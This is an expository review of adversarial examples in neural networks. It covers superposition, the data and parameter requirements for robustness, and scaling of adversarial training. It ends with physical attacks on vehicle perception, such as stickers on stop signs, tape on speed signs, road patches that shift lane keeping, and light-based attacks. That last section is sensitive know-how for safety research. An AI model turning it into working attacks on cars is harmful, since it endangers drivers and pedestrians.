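In the trained networks, the inputs for each class $c$ point in nearly the same direction as $w_c$. An attacker following the formula therefore changes every class's inputs in proportion to how much that class overlaps with $w_t - w_s$, even when the class is irrelevant to the choice between $s$ and $t$.

Attacks found by PGD closely matched the formula, with an average cosine similarity of 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10 dimensions, and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions, compared with zero for random directions. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because in a linear network the formula is also the gradient of the score gap, which PGD follows by design. Similarity stayed at 0.92 or above with a ReLU added to the output.

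Experiments that varied the amount of compression are more informative. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it learned directions at right angles to each other, and none of 1,000 attempted attacks changed its answer without also changing the correct answer. In a five-dimensional layer, raising the number of classes per dimension from one to four cut robust accuracy from 92.0% to 33.5%. Compression may not explain all of that drop, because the second-ranked class also tends to be closer to the top-ranked one when there are more classes.

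### Why attacks transfer

The same formula gives a geometric explanation of why attacks transfer between networks. If one network's directions are a rotated copy of another's, the overlaps between directions are the same in both. The rotation then cancels out of $W_e^\top(w_t - w_s)$, so the two networks have the same best attack.

Correlations in the data decide how similar the arrangements are. A network does better if features that often occur together interfere little, so strong correlations leave it few good arrangements to choose from. Stevinson and colleagues trained networks from different random starting weights on three kinds of data, with seven classes in two dimensions:

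| Correlations in the data | Effect on the arrangement | Attacks that transfer |
|---|---|---|
| None | Varies freely between networks | 5% |
| Classes occur in pairs | Partly fixed | 33% |
| Each class tends to occur with its neighbours in a ring | Almost fully fixed | 98% |

All these networks had to detect the same classes, yet the rate at which attacks transferred between them ranged from almost never to almost always. Sharing features is therefore not enough for transfer in this task, although the account of Ilyas and colleagues might suggest that it is. The networks must also store the features in similar arrangements. Attacks that fool only one network, like Nakkiran's, might exploit overlaps that other networks do not share.

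The transfer test used synthetic data, but image networks do show the similarity it requires. When Stevinson and colleagues trained classifiers on CIFAR10 from different starting weights, the classes overlapped in much the same pattern each time, with "cat" closer to "dog" than to most other classes. When they started from a network already trained on millions of other images, the resulting classifiers made almost no errors on CIFAR10, and the pattern became random. The geometric account predicts that attacks would transfer poorly between these pretrained classifiers.

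### Vision transformers with a bottleneck

To test the account on photographs, Stevinson and colleagues used vision transformers, networks that cut an image into patches and learn how the patches relate. They inserted a *bottleneck*, a layer with 2 to 10 dimensions, before the ten class outputs. For each successful attack, they compared how much the pixel changes shifted each class score with how much that class's direction overlapped with $w_t - w_s$. They left out the original and target classes because including them would have inflated the correlation. The attacks in the table had an L-infinity budget of 2/255.

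| Dimensions in the bottleneck | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between pushes and overlaps | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| Accuracy on clean images | 57.6% | 78.2% | 87.5% | 89.1% |
| Accuracy on blurred, noisy or otherwise corrupted images | 50.2% | 66.5% | 74.8% | 77.2% |
| Accuracy under attack | 11.5% | 12.9% | 13.4% | 13.8% |

The correlation falls as the bottleneck widens, as predicted, and it also fell in two other architectures. But some of the correlation follows from the bottleneck itself. With two dimensions, all ten class scores depend on just two numbers, so an attack cannot change one class's score without changing others in a pattern set by the classes' directions.

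The last row is evidence against any claim that overlap between classes is the main weakness of these networks. Widening the bottleneck to ten dimensions removed most of the overlap, but accuracy under attack hardly changed. Of the images the network classified correctly before the attack, the share it still classified correctly under attack fell from about 20% to 15%. Stevinson and colleagues conclude from these figures that the vulnerability is not just a loss of capacity, because accuracy on corrupted images rises and falls with clean accuracy while accuracy under attack does not. That conclusion is reasonable. Overlapping features in earlier layers might explain why the networks stay fragile after most of the class overlap is gone, but this experiment did not measure those features.

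### Low-rank representations and weight decay

A layer can be crowded without an explicit bottleneck, because training often confines its activity to a few dimensions, producing a *low-rank* representation. When Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers with 384-dimensional layers under increasing weight decay, the number of dimensions needed to account for 95% of the variance fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation between pushes and overlaps rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

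They warn that ordinary regularization may create vulnerability. Their measurements show only that the attacks took a different form, which doesn't necessarily mean that more of them succeeded. The correlation had also already reached 0.68 at nine dimensions. Nine dimensions are enough to hold ten class directions spaced as far apart as possible, so crowding may not explain most of the rise. In Tanay and Griffin's digit network, stronger weight decay made attacks harder. Weight decay could both reduce vulnerability, by shrinking weights that an attacker can use, and increase it, by pushing the remaining features closer together.

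Earlier work attributed the fragility of low-rank networks to weight matrices that stretch some directions far more than others. Stevinson and colleagues add that rank alone does not determine the attack. In the three-feature example, suppose $v_3$ pointed to $(0.71, 0.71)$, halfway between the other two. The layer would still have two dimensions, but adding feature 3 would raise both readings equally and leave the choice between features 1 and 2 unchanged.

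### Counting features in real networks

Nobody has a list of the features in a real network, so researchers estimate them with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activity pattern from a small number of them. Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on ResNet18s that were adversarially trained at different strengths on ImageNet. The more robust the network, the more accurately the autoencoder rebuilt its activity from a given number of directions. They interpret this as less superposition and say they know of no other explanation. Another possible explanation is that adversarial training confines the activity to fewer dimensions, which would make it easier to rebuild even if no features overlapped.

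Attacks also activated more dictionary features. In the last of the four stages studied, the average number rose from 126 on clean images to 351 under PGD, as one would expect if attackers combine many small overlaps. But the one-step attack raised it only to 128. One-step attacks usually fool undefended networks too, so a large increase in active features is probably not needed to cause an error. The autoencoder may also respond oddly to activity unlike anything in its training data.

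Gorton and Lewis could not change superposition directly in a real network. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) has the same limitation but extends the finding to a language model, GPT-2 Small. After adversarial training, the autoencoder's error was 2.65% lower, and 26% fewer features were active on a task that involves identifying which of two people a sentence refers to.

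The main contrary evidence comes from Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*. They take each dictionary feature's share $p_i$ of the total activity and compute an effective number of features:

$$F = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big)$$

$F$ is 50 if 50 features are equally active, and lower if a few dominate. Dividing $F$ by the number of neurons gives the degree of superposition. Adversarial training did not always lower this ratio, as it should if superposition causes vulnerability. With two classes, $F$ rose up to twofold. With ten classes, it fell by up to 60%, mostly in small networks. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR10, it fell by up to half in the early layers and rose up to fourfold in the deepest ones.

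Bereska and colleagues conclude that networks become robust by adding features if they have spare capacity and by dropping features if they don't. ImageNet has 100 times as many classes as CIFAR10, so Gorton and Lewis's networks may lack spare capacity. The results could also be compatible because $F$ measures how evenly activity is spread over features, not how harmful their overlaps are, so a network could store more features in a safer arrangement.

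### Primary cause or one of several

Gorton and Lewis think superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial examples, partly because it could explain six known facts, including why the examples transfer, why the changes look like noise and why adversarial training reduces accuracy. Other theories also explain several of these facts, so they are weak evidence for superposition over those theories. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient to cause adversarial vulnerability. An attacker uses whichever weakness needs the smallest change, and in their view that may be superposition in networks short of capacity and something else in others. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) judge that controlled examples link shared directions to vulnerability, but that the importance of superposition in deep networks in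 general is unresolved.

The weaker claim fits the evidence better. Superposition is not necessary for vulnerability, because a linear classifier that tells 3s from 7s is easy to fool and stores at most one feature, its score. Reducing 784 pixels to one number is compression but not superposition, since no later step could recover the pixels. Supporting the stronger claim would require reducing superposition throughout a real network, keeping the data and accuracy the same, and finding that most of the vulnerability disappears. The bottleneck experiment came closest, but it covered only the last layer, and accuracy under attack barely changed.

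Even if superposition is only a partial cause of adversarial examples, it helps explain the weights, which the linear account takes as given. If features overlap, a network's output will respond to inputs unrelated to the class in question, and the pattern of overlaps determines which inputs those are and how strongly they affect the output.

Superposition also changes what makes a feature non-robust. Ilyas and colleagues treat fragility as a property of a pattern in the data. For Stevinson and colleagues, the same pattern can be robust in a network that stores it at right angles to the directions that decide the answer, and fragile in a network where it overlaps with them. On this view, giving a network more dimensions could make it more robust without any change to the images. Ilyas and colleagues changed the images but kept the architecture, and robustness rose. That result is consistent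 with superposition if the altered images left the network with fewer features to store, which could be checked by counting features before and after the change.

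## Limits of data and model size, and what adversarial training achieves

If crowded layers make a network fragile, a larger network should be more robust. Other theorists attribute this fragility to a shortage of training examples, or of the computing time needed to find a robust classifier. These explanations are easier to test than most, because researchers have since run adversarial training on much larger networks and thousands of times more images than in early experiments.

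### Robustness takes more examples

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues showed in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) that a training set can be large enough for ordinary accuracy but far too small for robustness. In their Gaussian model, the label $y$ is +1 or −1, and an example is $y\theta$ plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of $d$ coordinates. The vector $\theta$ has length $\sqrt{d}$, and $\sigma$ can be as large as a small constant times $d^{1/4}$. The learner estimates $\theta$ by multiplying each training example by its label and averaging the results, then uses this average $w$ as the weights of a linear classifier.

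Suppose $d = 3{,}072$, each coordinate of $\theta$ is +1 or −1, and $\sigma = 3.7$:

1. With one training example, $w$ is mostly noise, but the noise is unrelated to new examples and largely cancels. A new example's score is on average 3,072 on the correct side, with a standard deviation of about 800, so the classifier is over 99.9% accurate.
2. An attacker with an L-infinity budget of 0.5 lowers the score by $0.5\|w\|_1$. The noise in $w$ does not cancel here, because the attacker matches the sign of every weight. The average weight has size 3.1, so the score falls by about 4,700, and the classifier gets about 98% of new examples wrong.
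3. With 14 training examples, the noise in each weight shrinks to about 1. The attack then lowers the score by only about 1,800, and accuracy under attack exceeds 99.9%.

In general, the noise left in each weight, $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$ after $n$ examples, must be small compared with $1/\varepsilon$. With $\sigma$ near its limit, $n$ must therefore grow like $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$. Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning algorithm can do much better. With fewer than about $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}/\log d$ examples, the expected error under attack is close to one half, no better than always giving the same answer. A few noisy examples give little information about each coordinate of $\theta$, so the attacker can subtract everything the learner could have inferred, and the two classes then look the same. The same change works against every learning algorithm, so adversarial examples also transfer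 in this model.

The extra data needed for robustness depends on the distribution. In a second model, every input value is +1 or −1, and each class has a typical pattern from which individual examples randomly deviate. Rounding each value to +1 or −1, whichever is nearer, removes any change smaller than 1, so one training example is again enough, with or without an attack. Adding a rounding layer reduced the number of training examples needed for robustness on MNIST, whose digits are nearly black and white, but made no significant difference on CIFAR10.

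Schmidt and colleagues also trained networks on subsets of real datasets. On SVHN, which has over 600,000 images, clean accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did as the training subsets grew. On CIFAR10, an adversarially trained network had enough capacity to classify every training image correctly under attack, but it classified only 47% of attacked test images correctly, compared with 87% of clean ones.

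### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, argue that robust networks also need many more parameters than ordinary ones. They measure fragility by the *Lipschitz constant*, the largest change in output per unit of change in the input. For $n$ training examples in $d$ dimensions and a network with $p$ parameters, it must be at least of order

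$$\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

up to logarithmic factors and a factor that depends on the noise. About $n$ parameters can be enough to fit the labels, but a smooth fit takes about $nd$. The theorem has three conditions:

- The labels contain noise, and the network fits them more closely than the true pattern alone would allow.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, or come from a mixture of distributions that do.
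- The output depends smoothly on the parameters, none of which is extremely large.

The proof starts with a single smooth function. By isoperimetry, its output is nearly the same for almost all inputs, so it cannot be close to +1 on many random inputs and close to −1 on many others. If inputs have length about 1 and the function has Lipschitz constant $L$, the probability that the function fits $n$ random labels is at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A network with $p$ parameters can represent roughly $e^p$ distinct functions. For at least one of them to have a reasonable chance of fitting the labels, $p$ must be at least about $nd/L^2$.

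MNIST has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels, so the law requires about 47 million parameters. But the robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' networks jumped from about 10% to about 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million. Bubeck and Sellke suggest replacing the pixel count $d$ with the smaller number of dimensions in which digits vary. A value between 15 and 150 gives 1 to 10 million parameters, which is closer to the experimental results. They call this comparison highly speculative, since the theorem concerns training error and L2 changes, whereas the experiments measured test accuracy under L-infinity attacks.

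For ImageNet, they assume an effective dimension about a hundred times smaller than the number of input values and arrive at 10 to 100 billion parameters. They suggest that existing robust networks, which have 0.1 to 1 billion, may therefore be too small. But they also cite an estimate that ImageNet's effective dimension is about 40. Multiplying this by 14 million images gives 560 million parameters, which existing networks already have. The law's result therefore depends too heavily on the effective dimension to show that ImageNet networks are too small.

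The assumption about the inputs matters just as much. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, proved a version for any distribution on a bounded region, but its limit is only $\sqrt{n/p}$, without the factor of $d$. *Does Order Matter* (2026) notes a later extension to the losses that classifiers commonly use. In every version, size is necessary for a smooth fit but does not guarantee one. Training can avoid the size requirement by stopping before the network fits the noise.

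### Fitting wrong labels

In *How benign is benign overfitting?*, Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020) found several wrong labels in both MNIST and CIFAR10. Ordinary networks usually fit such labels and still do well on new images, which theorists call *benign overfitting*. Sanyal and colleagues proved that this overfitting can make a classifier vulnerable to adversarial attack. For example, suppose the data fall into 100 equally likely small balls of radius $\rho$, each containing one class, and 1% of the training labels are wrong. With about 76,000 examples, there is a 95% chance that every ball contains a mislabelled one. Any classifier that fits the training set perfectly then has an error within $2\rho$ of every possible input.

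Their experiments agree with the theorem. When they gave random labels to a share of the MNIST digits, the error rate under attack rose sharply, while the ordinary error rate grew much more slowly. In a simpler task built from one picture of a 0 and one of a 1, most adversarial examples lay close to mislabelled training examples in the network's internal representation. Adversarial examples were far rarer early in training, before the network had fitted the wrong labels. Nakkiran's black and white images show the same effect, and *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) proves it can occur even when the true function is robust.

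Adversarial training only partly prevents a network from fitting wrong labels. Sanyal and colleagues gave random labels to 15% of MNIST, or about 9,000 digits. An ordinary network fitted all of them. An adversarially trained network failed to fit 997 training digits, 994 of which had random labels, so it still fitted most of the random labels.

Label noise is probably a minor cause in standard datasets. Sanyal and colleagues conclude that removing wrong labels is not enough to make a network robust. *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (2022) finds that human labelling mistakes do less damage than the uniformly random mistakes assumed in most theorems. Sanyal and colleagues also improved robustness without removing any noise, by training a network on CIFAR-100's detailed labels and then merging them into broader classes. Li and colleagues later used feature averaging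 to explain this kind of gain.

### Robust classifiers that are hard to find

Even when a robust classifier exists and the data are sufficient to identify it, there may be no practical algorithm for finding it. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) constructs a task with this property. The inputs look like ordinary Gaussian noise except in a hidden subspace, where the two classes are well separated. Even in that subspace, the distribution matches Gaussian noise on many of the averages an algorithm could use to tell them apart. A linear classifier can learn the task easily but not robustly. A moderate number of examples is enough to identify a robust classifier, but finding it takes a number of steps that grows exponentially with the dimension.

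The proof covers *statistical query* algorithms, such as stochastic gradient descent, which learn only from approximate averages over the data. It does not cover nearest-neighbour classifiers, though Bubeck and colleagues think these would also need exponentially many examples.

They also argue that data are not the main obstacle. If a robust classifier exists among a finite set of candidates, the number of examples needed to identify it grows only logarithmically with the number of candidates. For the Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues, this gives about $d$ examples, which is few by theoretical standards. In practice, even needing $\sqrt{d}$ times as much data, or 55 times as much for CIFAR10, would mean collecting and labeling many more photographs.

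Nobody has shown that photographs resemble this artificial task. The CIFAR10 result of Schmidt and colleagues doesn't settle whether they do, because either a shortage of data or a computational barrier would produce a network that memorizes its training images robustly but fails on new ones. Computational hardness can also help the defender. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) constructs a classifier whose adversarial examples are too hard for an attacker with limited computing power to find.

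### The best robust accuracies

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defended networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. It also accepts lower figures from attacks designed for a particular defence. When Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, analysed the leaderboard in July 2026, its newest entries were from 2024. These were the leaders:

| Dataset | Budget | Network | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
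|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | L-infinity, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 | about 365 million | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR10 | L2, 0.5 | WideResNet-70-16 | 267 million | 95.5% | 87.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | L-infinity, 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 | 267 million | 75.1% | 44.8% |
| ImageNet | L-infinity, 4/255 | Swin-L | about 200 million | 78.8% | 62.1% |

WideResNets are convolutional networks, and Swin-L is a vision transformer. The top-ranked CIFAR10 network under L-infinity attacks was trained on 500 million samples, most of them synthetic images from a generator. On ImageNet, 29 of the 30 listed networks used no extra training data.

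Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) set all four records in *MeanSparse* by modifying networks that others had already trained adversarially. They measured the average activity of each channel and replaced any value close to that average with the average itself. This removes small variations that an attacker can use but that contribute little to clean accuracy. It raised the robust accuracy of the leading CIFAR10 network from 73.7% to 75.3%.

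That improvement is less certain than the 73.7%, because the method also blocks gradients, which can make a network look more robust than it is. Amini and colleagues designed an attack to get around the blocking but tried it only on a small ResNet-18. The method raised that network's accuracy under ordinary PGD from 51.6% to 53.9%, and the new attack reduced this to 53.6%. The method also made an attack that uses no gradients less successful, so at least part of the improvement in the small network was probably real.

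### How robustness grows with scale

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how much data and size help. They adversarially trained WideResNets with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million synthetic CIFAR10 images, using generators of different quality. They then fitted the loss with a formula of the form

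$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of images. The first term falls as the network grows and the second as the data grow, while $E$ is what remains with unlimited amounts of both. Better synthetic images lower $B$ and $E$.

With good synthetic images, it was most efficient to increase $N$ and $D$ at roughly the same rate. The previous record holder had 267 million parameters and a robust accuracy of 70.7%. A network with 79 million parameters reached 71.6% using the same amount of computation because it trained on more images. A larger run then produced the network with 73.7% robust accuracy that Amini and colleagues later modified.

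The fitted formula levels off at about 90% robust accuracy, even with unlimited synthetic images that perfectly match the real ones. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching that level would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips then available. Their best network used a little over $10^{21}$. The estimate extends the curve roughly a billionfold beyond the data, so the 90% ceiling is much less certain than the fit at the scales they tested.

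To find out why there might be a ceiling, the researchers examined the 2,629 attacked test images that their best network got wrong. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 tried to classify each one. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four labeled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid, meaning they no longer showed their original class. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people agreed on the same wrong class.

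These 727 images are not adversarial examples by the definition used here, because the attack changed the correct answer. Leaving them out raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%. If people got all the other attacked images right, their average accuracy on the whole set would be 90.5%, which is close to the predicted ceiling. The agreement may be partly coincidental. The judges were few and not independent, and CIFAR10 images are so small that some are hard to recognize even before an attack. The human figure also depends on which network was attacked, since changes made to fool more robust networks tend to mislead people more.

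The invalid images also show that the gap Yang and colleagues measured between CIFAR10 classes does not guarantee that images stay recognizable within the usual budget. A change can make a horse unrecognizable without turning it into any particular image of another class.

Later work has not overturned the scaling study's main conclusion. The leaderboard record has risen by only 1.6 points, without more training. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compared 36 vision models and found that ten times more data reduced the success of attacks by 3.2%, and ten times more parameters by 13.4%. It used black-box attacks and image corruptions, so these figures are weak evidence about the worst case. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports large gains from giving a model extra computation when it answers, provided that its training lets it use that computation to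 follow security instructions. Most of the models it tested were small and handled both images and text.

### Robust overfitting

Image networks rarely get much worse on new images when ordinary training runs too long, but they do in adversarial training. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020) shows that, after some point, further adversarial training keeps lowering the loss on attacked training images but raises it on attacked test images. For a CIFAR10 network trained with an L2 budget of 0.5, stopping earlier reduced the error rate under attack from 31.1% to 28.4%. With early stopping, plain PGD training matched the best newer methods of the time, so much of their apparent advantage had come from comparing them with overtrained networks.

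Extra data has not removed the accuracy gap between training and test images. Before modifying one leading CIFAR10 network, Amini and colleagues measured its clean accuracy at 99.4% on training images and 93.3% on test images, a gap of about 6 points. Under attack, its accuracy was 94.7% on training images and 73.5% on test images, a gap of about 21 points.

Adversarial training takes less compute with one-step attacks, but it can suddenly leave a network defenceless against multi-step attacks, a failure called *catastrophic overfitting*. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports that this happened in half the runs of an otherwise strong method. With a safeguard added, it occurred in none of four runs, and a ResNet-18 reached 50.5% accuracy on CIFAR10 under AutoAttack.

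### The cost in clean accuracy

Bunzel compared the clean accuracy of 186 adversarially trained networks with that of ordinary networks. Compared with ordinary networks of the same or similar architecture, the average drop in accuracy was 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 with the L-infinity budget, 3.5 with the L2 budget, 17.5 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. Compared with the best ordinary network for each dataset, the drops were 8 to 29 points. These differences only approximate the effect of adversarial training, because the ordinary networks' accuracies come from other publications with different training methods and about half the architecture matches are inexact.

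Part of the loss in accuracy comes from unusual images. Sanyal and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks often fail to fit rare but correctly labelled training images, such as an odd-looking cat, and then misclassify similar test images. Training cannot easily distinguish a rare cat from a dog mislabelled as a cat when there is only one example.

More data and larger networks have reduced the loss of clean accuracy that comes with adversarial training. In 2018, Schmidt and colleagues' network had a clean accuracy of 87% and a robust accuracy of 47% on CIFAR10. Bartoldson and colleagues' network reached 93.7% and 73.7% with the same limit on perturbation size. Tsipras and colleagues proved that accuracy and robustness can conflict in a way that no amount of data could resolve. But both figures rose together on CIFAR10, so most of the early loss there must have had other causes.

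### Changes outside the training budget

Adversarial training protects best against the kind and size of change used in training. Amini and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR10 with an L-infinity budget of 8/255 and attacked it with other budgets before adding their own method:

| L-infinity budget in the attack | 0 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 84.6% | 68.9% | 49.1% | 28.1% | 12.0% |

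Changing the attack's norm also weakens the protection. The same network was 60% accurate under L2 attacks with a budget of 0.5. The network trained against such attacks in the study of robust overfitting reached 71.6%, though the two studies used different attacks, so the difference is approximate. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten RobustBench networks and found that attacks under several norms exposed failures that a test with one norm had missed.

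Text classifiers have the same limitation. In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), adversarial training with a strong attack reduced that attack's success rate on spam classifiers to below 10%. Larger models needed less additional computation to reach this level, as a proportion of their original training computation. After training with a weaker attack that inserts random tokens, no model of any size reached it.

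### How much vulnerability remains

The scaling study is good evidence that shortages of data and parameters limit robustness, because it varied each while keeping the training method fixed. But these shortages don't explain why ordinary networks fail so completely. Amini and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 in the ordinary way, and it classified 94% of clean CIFAR10 images correctly but none under attack with a budget of 4/255. With adversarial training, the same architecture classified 69% correctly at that budget without any extra images. Most of the improvement at small budgets therefore comes from changing what the network has to learn, and extra data and parameters improve robustness further.

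After the attack, 1,902 of the 10,000 test images still showed their class but fooled the 73.7% network. The network also got 632 images wrong without any attack, and some of these may be among the 1,902. Genuine adversarial examples therefore exist for an estimated 13% to 19% of the test images, even after training on 500 million samples. Another 7% are invalid because they no longer show their original class after the attack, so no defence should be expected to get them right.

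The remaining vulnerability does not show which shortage is responsible. The enormous amount of computation needed to reach 90% could mean that robust classifiers are hard to find, or that WideResNets and PGD training are inefficient and a better method exists. The 79-million-parameter network beat a network three times its size without using more computation, which supports the second explanation for at least part of the gap.

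## Attacks on the perception of real vehicles

These accuracy figures come from *digital attacks*, in which the attacker writes altered pixel values directly into the network's input. Someone who could do that in a car would already have access to its computer and could do harm more simply. A *physical attack* changes something outside the car, such as a sign, the road surface or the light that reaches a sensor. The change has to remain effective at different distances, in different weather and when captured by the car's own camera.

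### What happens between a sign and the network

An attacker does not control how a car's camera captures a road sign. If the camera produces images 1,280 pixels wide and covers an angle of 50°, a sign 75 centimetres across spans about 21 pixels from 50 metres away and 103 pixels from 10 metres. At the longer distance, each pixel averages the light from a patch of the sign 3.6 centimetres wide, so any finer pattern blurs into a single colour. The viewing angle also changes as the car approaches, and sun, shade and headlights alter the brightness. The camera then adjusts exposure and colour and removes noise.

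Printing loses information too. In *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024), researchers printed six pictures with changes of 2 to 16 brightness levels out of 255, photographed the prints with a phone and gave the photographs to a classifier. Printing distorted the changes more than anything else did. Attacks that accounted for how the classifier responded to the photographed prints often reduced its accuracy to zero, but the same changes worked poorly when given to the classifier digitally. The test was much easier for the attacker than a road would be, because the prints lay in front of a phone and software corrected the perspective. Most attacks on vehicles use visible stickers, patches or shadows instead.

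### One pattern for many views

A pattern designed for one viewpoint often fails from another. To make it hold up, attackers optimize its average effect over a range of conditions. Let $t$ stand for one combination of distance, angle, lighting and printing error, and $t(x+\delta)$ for the image that the camera would then record. The attack looks for

$$\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} \; \mathbb{E}_{t}\left[L(\theta, t(x+\delta), y)\right]$$

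This is the PGD problem with the loss averaged over viewing conditions. A pattern that works from only one spot adds little to the average, so the search tends to produce coarse, high-contrast shapes that still work when blurred or tilted. Because one change has to work from every view, it usually needs to be larger or more visible than a change made for a single image. The attacker also has to guess the range of conditions, and a pattern optimized for dry daylight may fail at night.

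### Early demonstrations

Kurakin and colleagues ran the first test with printed pictures in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016). They printed altered photographs, photographed the prints with a phone and fed the results to Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet. With one-step changes of up to 16 brightness levels, the network misclassified about two-thirds of the pictures. According to *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), the prints seemed to fool the network only when they were directly in front of the camera, with little variation in light, distance or angle.

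In 2018, Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a stop sign, in a pattern optimized over many distances and angles. The classifier they tested gave the wrong label they had chosen in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of video frames from a moving car. This is evidence against some researchers' conclusion that moving cars were safe because their view of a sign keeps changing. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) covers both the argument and this evidence. However, the classifier was a research network that labelled cropped pictures of signs, and no car acted on its output.

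In 2019, Tencent's Keen Security Lab put three small stickers on a road, and a Tesla's Autopilot steered into the oncoming lane. In 2020, researchers at the security company McAfee used a strip of black tape to lengthen the middle bar of the 3 on a 35 mph sign. The camera in a 2016 Tesla read the limit as 85 mph, and the cruise control began to accelerate. A newer version of the same camera did not make the mistake, so the result may not apply to later cars.

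*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) describes a more systematic attack on a production car. The researchers could not see inside the car's sign reader, so they developed the patterns on other models. They varied the images at random during optimization and shaped the changes to suit speed-limit signs so that people would notice them less. The printed signs consistently fooled the car in real driving.

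Attackers can also target lane keeping by altering the road surface. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a patch resembling dirt on the road that shifts the detected lane to the left, causing a lane-centring system to steer left. These systems are common in cars with Level 2 automation, in which the driver must stay ready to take over. However, the driver may not have time to intervene. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) notes that such patches can move a car out of its lane within a driver's reaction time.

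Other attacks rely on light. Researchers have used flashlights, headlights, reflected sunlight and shadows to make classifiers misidentify signs. GhostStripe uses light patterns that people cannot see. Reflective patches can cause errors at night when a car's headlights shine on them. Attacks that use only light may leave no trace on the sign.

### Commercial sign readers and memory

Nearly all the published success rates for sign attacks came from models trained by academics. In work presented in 2025, researchers tested published attacks on the sign readers built into commercial cars. Some attacks succeeded every time against a particular function of a particular system, but success on one system did not generalize to others, and overall success rates were much lower than earlier papers suggested.

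One probable reason is a design the researchers call spatial memorization. Once the car detects a sign, it keeps the sign in memory and displays it until the car has passed the sign's location. This helps in ordinary driving, where a truck can briefly block the view, but it also changes what an attacker has to do.

A simple calculation shows by how much. Suppose an attack on a real stop sign succeeds in 90% of video frames, and the sign is in view for 30 frames, or about one second. A system without memory would miss the sign nine-tenths of the time. A system that remembers any detection misses it only if the attack succeeds in all 30 frames. If the frames were independent, the probability would be

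$$0.9^{30} \approx 0.04$$

The attack would therefore hide the sign on only about 4% of approaches. But memory makes attacks with fake signs more effective. If the sign reader mistakes a harmless poster for a stop sign in just 10% of frames, it will display a stop sign on about 96% of approaches.

Consecutive frames are similar, so real errors come in runs, which makes hiding a sign easier and faking one harder than in this calculation. A system may also wait for several detections before it displays anything. Even so, memory should make a sign harder to hide and easier to fake than it would be in a system without memory.

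The car's memory of signs also gives more weight to the early part of the approach. At 50 metres, the attacker's pattern may have blurred away while the sign's shape and colour are still recognizable. If the car records the sign then, an attack that works perfectly from 10 metres comes too late. A frame-by-frame figure such as Eykholt's 84.8% therefore does not show how often a commercial car would miss the sign. The researchers who tested commercial systems defined new measures of attack success that account for this memory, and some of their results contradicted claims in earlier papers.

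The commercial tests weaken the common inference that if a network misreads a sign, cars will misread it too. They do not show that commercial networks are robust, because a fragile network with memory could produce the same low success rates for attacks that hide signs. The attacks that succeeded every time show that memory does not always help.

### Depth from two cameras

Reading a sign takes one camera, but avoiding an obstacle also requires an estimate of its distance. A stereo camera uses two lenses a distance $B$ apart. A nearby object appears in noticeably different positions in the two images, and a distant one in almost the same position. If the positions differ by $d$ pixels, and the focal length measured in pixels is $f$, the object's distance is

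$$Z = \frac{fB}{d}$$

The difficult step is matching each point in one image to the same point in the other. If an object is covered in identical stripes, several matches look almost equally good. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and lenses 12 centimetres apart, the position of an object 12 metres away differs by 10 pixels between the two images. If the software chooses a neighbouring stripe and this difference is off by 4 pixels, the estimated distance becomes 8.6 or 20 metres. The same mismatch causes a larger error when it makes the object seem farther away.

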